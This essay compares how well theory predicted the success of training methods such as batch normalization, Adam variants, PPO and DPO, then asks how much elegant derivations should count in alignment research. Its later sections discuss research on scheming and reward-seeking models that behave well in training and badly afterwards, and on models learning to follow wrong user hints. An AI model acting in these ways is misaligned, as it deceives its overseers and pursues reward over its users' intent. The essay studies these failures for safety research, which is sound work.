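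μP's main prediction has held up better than the reasons for it. With batch normalization, the reason failed completely and the method did not. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added layers to a network that standardize each neuron's values over a batch. If z is the neuron's value for one example, the layer outputs

γ · (z − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation) + β,

where γ and β are learned. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The purpose was to reduce internal covariate shift, meaning the change in the distribution of a network's activations as its parameters change. When early layers change, later layers receive different inputs and have to adjust, which Ioffe and Szegedy thought slowed training. With batch normalization, a leading image classifier reached its old accuracy in 7% of the training steps.

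That result supports the method but does little to explain why it works. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) cites a complaint by Lipton and Steinhardt that nobody had rigorously shown covariate shift to be the cause.

If batch normalization worked by reducing shifts in the distribution of each layer's inputs, putting those shifts back should remove the benefit. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2018) compared an image classifier trained without batch normalization, with it, and with random noise added after every batch normalization layer. The noise's mean and variance changed at each step, so the layers received less stable inputs than in the network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with normal batch normalization, and much better than the one without. Adding the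 same noise to the network without batch normalization stopped it from training at all.

Even if the next normalization layer removes much of the added shift, the weights in between still receive the shifted inputs, which should do harm if the original explanation is right. Santurkar and colleagues also measured, without adding noise, how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it are updated. They found at least as much change with batch normalization as without it. A 25-layer linear network had almost no shift until they added batch normalization, yet adding it made training much better.

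"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposed that batch normalization helps by making the loss smoother, so that a gradient stays accurate over a longer step, rather than by stabilizing the layers' inputs. This explanation came after the fact, but it led to a new, testable prediction that other kinds of normalization would also help if they smoothed the loss. Three of them worked about as well as batch normalization, even though they made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network with no normalization.

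The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says the covariate-shift explanation of batch normalization "seems not to be a valid explanation", but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches it. Someone who only uses batch normalization layers isn't harmed by believing this explanation, but it would mislead anyone trying to design a better layer.

### The cases side by side

The last column gives the confidence that the stated result is correct.

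| Method | Grounding | Prediction before testing | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, K-FAC | Invariance, guarantee | Closer approximations learn faster | False on small image models, true in steps on language models | Medium |
| AMSGrad | Guarantee | Repairing Adam's proof improves training | No consistent gain on small tasks | Medium |
| AdamW | Check for an error | Separate weight decay is easier to tune | True, and it became the default | High |
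| Shampoo | Guarantee | Two small matrices can replace AdaGrad's huge one | True, with a new exponent or Adam's step lengths | High |
| Sophia | Objective (curvature) | Faster than AdamW | No significant gain over tuned AdamW | Medium |
| Muon | Objective (spectral norm) | Equal singular values speed up training | Faster, but unequal values also work | Medium |
| TRPO | Guarantee | Limiting KL divergence prevents bad updates | One limit worked across tasks, but far above the proved one | High |
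| PPO's clipping | None at first | None | Became the default | High |
| Dr. GRPO | Check for an error | Removing two biases helps | Little difference | Medium |
| DPPO | Guarantee | Limiting probability shifts beats limiting ratios | Better on maths, unclear on code | Medium |
| DPO | Objective | Preference pairs can replace the reward model | Works when tuned, but can make good answers less likely | High |
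| CHES score | Check for an error | Similar answers in a pair cause displacement | True on small models | Medium |
| IPO | Objective | Less drift than DPO | Less drift, no consistent gain in quality | Medium |
| μP | Invariance | The best learning rate doesn't depend on width | Mostly true, partly for other reasons | High |
| Batch normalization | Informal explanation | Stable layer inputs speed up training | The method works, the explanation failed | High |

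Theoretical guarantees have rarely led to predictions about real networks that could have turned out wrong, because real networks violate the guarantees' assumptions from the start. Researchers can measure how far networks depart from those assumptions, but the proved limits are too strict to use anyway. Practical approximations kept the quantities in these theorems, such as TRPO's KL divergence and Shampoo's pair of matrices, but not the constants and exponents.

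Deriving a method from an objective has a mixed record of predicting robustness. Dropping the reward model in DPO was risky but worked, even though the algebra describes an optimum that training never reaches. Developers can measure how well DPO's assumption about preferences fits, for example with triangle-curl, but they can't predict from a bad fit how much worse the model will be. In some tests of the natural gradient and Muon, inexact versions did as well as the exact one or better, which is evidence against the stated reason these methods work.

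The two invariances in the table differ in how easy they are to test. Someone who doubts μP can train three small models of different widths and check whether the best learning rate changes. The natural gradient's invariance to parameterization is equally sound mathematically, but it doesn't imply that the method will train faster than a less invariant one, and K-FAC's lead suggests that it needn't. Approximation weakened both invariances, but with μP, people could measure which assumption had failed and adjust the rule.

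Checking a method for a specific error has been the most dependable kind of grounding in one respect, because the errors identified this way have always been real. These checks need few assumptions and little approximation, but they don't predict how much an error matters. Decoupling weight decay helped nearly everyone who used Adam, while the biases introduced by GRPO's divisions seem to have done little harm.

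After-the-fact explanations have been most useful when they led to new tests or methods. The explanation that batch normalization works by smoothing the loss landscape correctly suggested that other normalizations would work too, and an explanation of the Shampoo optimizer led to a new optimizer, Muon.

### Why these cases can't give a success rate

Counting the rows in which theory did well would be misleading, because researchers usually test a method this thoroughly only once it is well known. The failures of AMSGrad and Sophia are visible because both methods were already prominent. Researchers probably never publish an optimizer derived from theory if it loses its first trials. Failed heuristics may be even harder to find, since there is no theorem to publish.

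Theorists often explain heuristics after they succeed, as they did with Adam, PPO and batch normalization, and this can badly distort the record. Suppose researchers try 100 derived methods and 1,000 ad hoc ones, and 5% of each succeed, giving 5 derived successes and 50 ad hoc ones. If theorists later explain half of the 50, then 30 of the 55 successes (55%) will have a theory, compared with only 95 of the 1,045 failures (9%). Theory would seem strongly linked to success even though deriving a method from theory had not made it more likely to succeed.

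It helps to count only predictions made before the tests, but it's often unclear which came first. Yang and Hu derived μP to study how infinitely wide networks learn. The paper that argued for hyperparameter transfer also reported the experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much the results shaped the argument. Later tests on new kinds of model, such as Kim and colleagues' experiments with Muon, are clearer evidence because the argument came first.

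Published gains are also too large on average. Wen and colleagues list ten optimizers whose papers claimed speedups over AdamW, nine of them at least twofold. None of the ones they tested came close to doubling the speed of a tuned AdamW. This is evidence that the original papers used weak baselines. It doesn't show how many failures went unpublished, which nobody seems to have counted.

Extrapolating to larger models doesn't solve the problem. Volkova and colleagues fitted a separate curve of loss against model size and amount of data for each optimizer, and found that leaving out a single run could change the coefficients drastically. One of AdamW's coefficients was 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612. Making the optimizers share most of the coefficients gave more stable results, but the largest model they tested had only 1.5 billion parameters.

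The cases aren't independent. K-FAC, Shampoo and Muon all use matrices to transform a layer's gradient. TRPO, PPO, GRPO and DPPO share a surrogate objective, and IPO starts from DPO's derivation. Grouping them this way leaves perhaps five or six separate cases. Even five successes out of five would be weak evidence, since a selection rule that is right only 55% of the time would achieve that about one time in 20.

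Selection biases experiments within a single method much less. Batch normalization's fame explains why Santurkar and colleagues studied it, but not why the noisy network trained so well. The same goes for Benzing's controls on K-FAC and for Engstrom and colleagues' runs of TRPO with PPO's code changes. Such experiments can show whether a method works for the reason its designers gave, though not how often theory leads to a successful method.

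## How much should an elegant derivation count as evidence in alignment research?

An elegant derivation is weak evidence that a method will work. It can be a good reason to test one proposal before another, but a specific prediction that came true is much stronger evidence. This is harder to accept in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, because some of the failures researchers worry about may never show up in a test.

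### Elegance, proof and prediction

An argument is elegant if it is simple, brings apparently separate things under one principle and leaves few choices open. DPO's derivation does well on all three criteria. It takes a few lines, merges reward learning and policy training into one loss, and leaves little to set besides β. But proving that a conclusion follows from assumptions is different from predicting what an experiment will find.

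A method can have any one of these without the others. AMSGrad has a correct proof but didn't consistently improve training. The fitted formula for learning rates from Zhou, Xing and colleagues predicts good settings for large models, though nobody derived its exponents. People tend to confuse the three because a single derivation often seems to offer all of them, and because readers can judge its elegance quickly.

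### Why would elegance be evidence at all?

In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister explains scientific taste as a kind of induction. Scientists come to like the features of successful theories, then expect new theories to have them. On this account, taste carries information because it reflects a track record, but it adjusts slowly to new evidence. Astronomers had long expected heavenly bodies to move in circles, and Copernicus kept the circles. Kepler's ellipses fitted the observations much better but offended the established taste.

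If McAllister is right, it matters where researchers formed their taste. Many optimization theorists formed theirs on convex problems, where convergence proofs and good results went together. According to LeCun, a preference for such proofs helped keep researchers away from neural networks for over a decade. Alignment researchers have even less relevant experience to draw on, since nobody has yet aligned a system far more capable than people. Their taste for elegant theory comes largely from success at other problems in mathematics and physics.

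Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a more exact reason to prefer simple theories in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). They used a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a theory will predict new data from

log L − k,

where L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the theory gives to the data already in hand, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A flexible theory fits the noise as well as the pattern, and subtracting k corrects for this. Suppose a straight line with 2 parameters has a log L of −100 and a wiggly curve with 10 parameters has −95. Their scores are −102 and −105, so the line should predict better even though the curve fits better.

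For a training method, the counterpart of Akaike's k is the number of choices that its designers tuned on their benchmarks. A method that does well with two tuned settings has a better chance of doing well elsewhere than one that needed ten. These choices can't be counted from the derivation alone, because it can leave out important ones, such as K-FAC's damping scheme and Muon's polynomial coefficients. Akaike's result also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, but alignment researchers mostly want to know about future models, which may differ from today's in ways that affect whether a method works.

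In *Lost in Math* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that particle physicists trusted beauty too much. Many expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the partners that supersymmetry predicts for the known particles, partly because the theory is beautiful and would explain away some suspiciously fine-tuned numbers. The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 but no such partners. Fundamental physics is especially vulnerable to this mistake because the decisive experiments that could correct it are rare and expensive, and much the same may be true of alignment.

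### Putting numbers on it

Nobody knows how common elegance is among good and bad proposals, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed methods would beat a tuned baseline, and that 60% of those are elegant, compared with 40% of the rest. Then 420 proposals are elegant, and 60 of them would beat the baseline. An elegant proposal therefore has about a 14% chance of beating the baseline, compared with 10% for all proposals.

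Now suppose each proposal makes a risky prediction, one that usually fails unless the theory is at least partly right. The prediction comes true for 50 of the 100 good proposals (50%) and 45 of the 900 others (5%). A proposal whose prediction came true then has a 53% chance of being good.

| Evidence | Share of good proposals | Share of the rest | Chance that the proposal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
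| None | | | 10% |
| Elegance | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| Elegance, if far more common among good proposals | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| A risky prediction came true | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| Both, if they are independent | 30% | 2% | 62.5% |

The result depends on the ratio between the two shares, which is 1.5 for elegance and 10 for the prediction. For elegance to be as strong evidence as the prediction, 60% of good proposals and only 6% of bad ones would have to be elegant. Six percent seems far too low, given how many elegant optimizers have failed to beat AdamW.

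The 5% deserves as much scrutiny as the derivation's elegance. A prediction that the loss will go down comes true for almost any optimizer that runs, so it isn't evidence for any particular one. A prediction that a particular learning rate will still be best at 16 times the width is much easier to get wrong.

The 60% and 40% assume that the derivation came before the method. If designers instead find a method by trial and then look for a theorem that leads to it, bad methods can end up with derivations as elegant as those of good ones. The ratio then falls to 1, the chance goes back to 10%, and elegance is no longer evidence. Designers have a reason to work this way, since reviewers held AdamW's lack of theory against it. Selection effects also distort the record, so we can't use the cases in this literature to estimate the true shares.

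When good proposals are rarer, even a successful prediction leaves a lot of doubt. If only 1% of proposals would work, elegance raises the chance that one will work to 1.5%, and the risky prediction raises it to 9%. Someone looking for a method that will keep a highly capable system safe may be closer to this situation.

### The dispute over theory in alignment

Sceptics of theory often cite PPO's success over TRPO as a precedent. They also point to alignment research, where training on human feedback made language models much more useful and better behaved. More principled programmes, such as the work on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have had no comparable effect on the models people use.

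I don't think either precedent can carry much weight on its own.

Most of PPO's lead came from code changes that would also have helped TRPO. The other comparison is between programmes with different aims, since decision theorists weren't trying to improve chatbots. Training on human feedback also uses a derived objective, and it has been shown to work mainly on tasks where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Many supporters of the experimental approach accept that supervising models this way will get harder once people can no longer judge the work.

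The sceptics' better argument is that long chains of reasoning go wrong without experiments to correct them. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, all ten are right only 35% of the time. People knew for thousands of years that offspring resemble their parents and that some animals leave more offspring than others, yet nobody worked out natural selection from this until the 19th century. On this view, alignment researchers should deliberately produce deception and similar failures in small, harmless models, study them there, and build theory from the results.

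The history of engineering is less comforting than LeCun implies. Roughly half a century passed between James Watt's improved steam engine and Sadi Carnot's theory of its limits. That delay did little harm, but a similar delay in understanding very capable AI could be disastrous.

Nate Soares of MIRI gives the main reason to distrust methods that merely work now. In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), he argues that a system's abilities may come to generalize much further than its alignment does, so that techniques that looked fine on weaker systems stop working. Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues make a related argument in *You Are What You Eat* (2025). Developers shape a model indirectly, through data, and two models that behave alike on those data can differ in internal structure and behave differently elsewhere. The researchers therefore want a science of how data produce that structure.

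If these arguments are right, good results on today's models are weaker evidence than they look. But a theory confirmed only on today's models may also fail on stronger ones. A theory that has already predicted a change between weaker and stronger models would help, but needing one doesn't make any existing candidate more likely to be true.

Some writers take a position in between. Adam Shimi's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022) judges alignment proposals by how much their failures teach, so an elegant idea can be worth pursuing even if it is probably wrong. Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) argues that conceptual work is harder to evaluate than empirical work because there are fewer experiments or formal checks to test it.

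The 2025 post *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* argues that AI safety needs more theory, but says some projects are a thin excuse for scientists to fund their existing hobbies. It also faults some critics for dismissing even mild improvements to known techniques as too theoretical. It warns that useful theorists can fall into "elegance traps", where they get promising early results, then keep extending one big programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas or applications.

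The post defends elegance by listing Cantor, Dirac, Dan Shechtman and Andrew Wiles as people who followed their sense of it before others understood their work, though it adds that more testing and explaining might have brought the breakthroughs sooner. Shechtman is an odd example, because his discovery of quasicrystals began with an unexpected pattern in an experiment. The list also leaves out everyone who followed a sense of elegance without success.

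The post's more interesting claim is that no formula, such as description length, fully captures elegance. It compares elegance to positional judgement in chess, which a strong player can explain without reducing it to a calculation. If so, an expert's sense of elegance might be much better evidence than the ratio of 1.5 implies. But chess players train their judgement on thousands of games with clear results. Until alignment theorists have similar feedback, it is hard to tell which of them have good judgement.

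### Failures that a test can miss

Lessons from optimizers may not apply to alignment. Researchers can quickly spot a bad optimizer because they measure how fast the loss falls in every training run, but an alignment failure may be rare, hidden or irreversible.

Testing can miss failures simply because they are rare. If 10,000 independent tests turn up no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. There could still be up to about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

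A small experiment in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) shows how a failure can stay hidden. An agent in a grid learned to reach a piece of cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Partway through training, the agent headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese if it was on the way. Later, it went straight to the cheese. An evaluator who always put the cheese in the corner would see success at both stages and could not tell that the earlier agent was heading for the corner rather than the cheese.

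Practitioners found Adam and PPO by trying many things and dropping what didn't work. This approach is sensible only if they can recover from the failures, so irreversible failures undermine the main advantage of heuristics.

All this makes a guarantee more valuable, because a theorem covers cases nobody has tested, as long as its assumptions hold. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of a serious failure, and a new method comes with a theorem that rules the failure out under certain assumptions. If those assumptions have a 20% chance of holding, and the method is otherwise no worse, the risk falls to 0.8%. The method then prevents 2 units of expected harm if a failure would do 1,000 units of harm, and 2,000 if it would do a million.

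The higher stakes make the method a thousand times as valuable, but only evidence about the system can change the 20% figure. If measurements raised it to 90%, the risk would fall to 0.1%, so checking the assumptions is worth far more here than refining the proof.

Elegance may even be evidence against a method, because theorists often get a short proof by assuming away whatever makes the real problem messy. The theorem by Kuba and colleagues that covers PPO is neat partly because it assumes exact advantages and perfect updates.

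Weak evidence matters more when there is no strong evidence, at least for deciding what to study next. If two proposals take equal effort to test, it makes sense to start with the one that has a 14% chance of working rather than the one that has a 10% chance. But such weak evidence doesn't justify relying on a method that still has an 86% chance of failing.

### Theories of what reinforcement learning selects

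Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, announced in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that testing current models had become its second priority. Its main effort now goes into predicting whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, because tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. This kind of research is a good example of how a theory can be elegant, or even proved, without correctly predicting how AI systems will behave.

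Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrowed an equation from evolutionary biology. They call any measurable property of a prompt and its answer a trait, for example agreement with a user's mistake. Let s be an answer's score for the trait, T the average score, and ω the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Averaging ωs over the old answers gives the new value of T. Since ω averages to 1, the change is

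ΔT = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose a model chooses among four answers with equal probability, and an update changes the probabilities to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. If the first and third answers have the trait, its level rises by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. The covariance between the ratios and the trait is (1.6 + 0.8)/4 − 0.5, which is also 0.1.

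George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. (The full version has another term for cases where an answer's score changes during the update.) It is elegant, since one line covers both widowbirds' tails and language models, and it needs almost no assumptions. It also can't be wrong, so it would hold just as well if the update were random.

Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic and added a hint from a supposed user to each question. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model ended up ignoring them. When they were right at least half the time, the model in some runs learned to rely on them so heavily that it followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The covariances, summed over training, matched the measured change to within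 0.016 on average.

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a model with 2 billion parameters, and the equation's figures had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. These results show that the researchers could estimate both sides of the equation accurately from samples, but they don't test a theory of which traits will spread. At hint accuracies of 75% and 90%, two out of three runs became followers. The equation accounts for every run, but only with ω, which requires the updated model. The researchers say plainly that the equation accounts for changes and doesn't forecast them.

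The same paper also reports a more modest observation that could have turned out false. Features that correlated with high reward before training generally became stronger, and those that correlated with low reward became weaker, until both levelled off after three to five updates. Researchers can measure these correlations before training, so they can use them to make testable predictions about other models.

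*Physics of RL*, a post with a mathematical toy model, goes further and predicts when a model will become a reward-seeker. By this the post means a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on it, instead of just doing things that happen to earn reward. Such a model could behave well throughout training and badly afterwards. The toy model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, whose simplest form is

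dp/dt = p(1 − p)(R − H),

where p is the share of answers that involve reward-seeking, and R and H are the average rewards of reward-seeking and of ordinary task-specific habits. A rare pattern spreads slowly at first, because p is small. Meanwhile the habits improve too, and if they catch up in time, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops spreading.

More varied training tasks favour reward-seeking over habits. Suppose practice on one task improves reward-seeking skill by 1 unit on that task and by 0.2 on every other task, while habits don't transfer at all. With 10 equally practised tasks, reward-seeking improves 2.8 times as fast as the habits, and with 100 tasks it improves 20.8 times as fast. In the post's model, reward-seeking can overtake habits even from a very low starting share if the tasks are varied enough. On a log-log plot of task variety against starting share, the boundary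 between reward-seeking winning and habits winning is nearly a straight line.

The post describes several of its assumptions as probably unrealistic, including that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. A commenter adds that task-specific drives might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn, which would reverse the advantage. Another points out that the model doesn't penalize the extra reasoning. But the post also proposes testing the prediction by giving small language models a known advantage from reward-seeking, training them on single tasks and then on several at once, and checking whether the curves have the predicted shape.

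*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers want to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate this subject with quantities that people can compare and test, and they report verifying the framework on several training pipelines and models.

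Experimental confirmation of a derivation is stronger evidence when the experiment could have contradicted it. If part of a decomposition holds by construction, as the Price equation does, its agreement with experiments mostly shows that the measurements were good. The prediction in *Physics of RL* that more varied training favours reward-seeking might well be false, so confirming it would mean more. A developer could test it by holding compute constant and changing only the mix of tasks.

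In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that the model's grader favored one thing while another authority, such as users or the law, favored something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checkable tasks, and found no such effect.

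This was one person's course project on one model, so it doesn't refute much. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform for reward-seeking to spread. But a supporter could say this after any negative result. The explanation would be more convincing if someone measured the variety of a model's training and wrote down what the theory implies before running the test.

The gridworld experiment with the cheese also began with a prediction, this time from singular learning theory, a Bayesian account of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe. In its standard form, the theory gives each solution a score of roughly

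n × error + λ log n,

where n is the amount of data, λ measures the solution's complexity, and lower scores are better. Take a simple solution with an error of 0.1 and a λ of 5, and a complex one with an error of 0.02 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 examples their scores are about 135 and 158, so the simple one wins. With 2,000 they are 238 and 192, and the complex one takes over.

When the theory is applied to reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) as the error, it predicts that agents will move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. As predicted, the agent's regret fell in steps while its estimated complexity rose in steps.

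This is a success for a theory-led approach, but the prediction wasn't very risky, since many people would expect a learner to pick up simple strategies before complex ones. The agent also learned by policy gradients, which the Bayesian theory doesn't directly describe. The measure of complexity could matter more for safety than the prediction, because it might reveal a change of strategy that wouldn't show up in an ordinary score. Whether it can do that in a large language model is still open.

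### Questions for a principled proposal

Someone deciding whether to rely on a derived alignment method could start with these.

- What did the theory predict before anyone had looked, and would a wrong theory have predicted it too? If the answer is an identity or a result the designers already knew, the prediction adds very little.
- Which assumption would do the most damage if it were false, and has anyone measured it on a model like the one in question? Researchers have done this for μP.
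- Does a more exact version work better? If it works worse, as happened with K-FAC on small image models, the method probably works for some other reason.
- What does the program contain that the derivation doesn't? It is worth removing those parts one at a time, and adding them to the older method as well.
- Would the test have caught the failure that the method is meant to prevent? One way to find out is to train a model to have that failure on purpose and see whether the test notices.
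- How does the method behave when its assumptions fail? A method that gets gradually worse gives its users some warning, while one that works perfectly until it suddenly doesn't may be more dangerous than a heuristic that everyone knows to watch.
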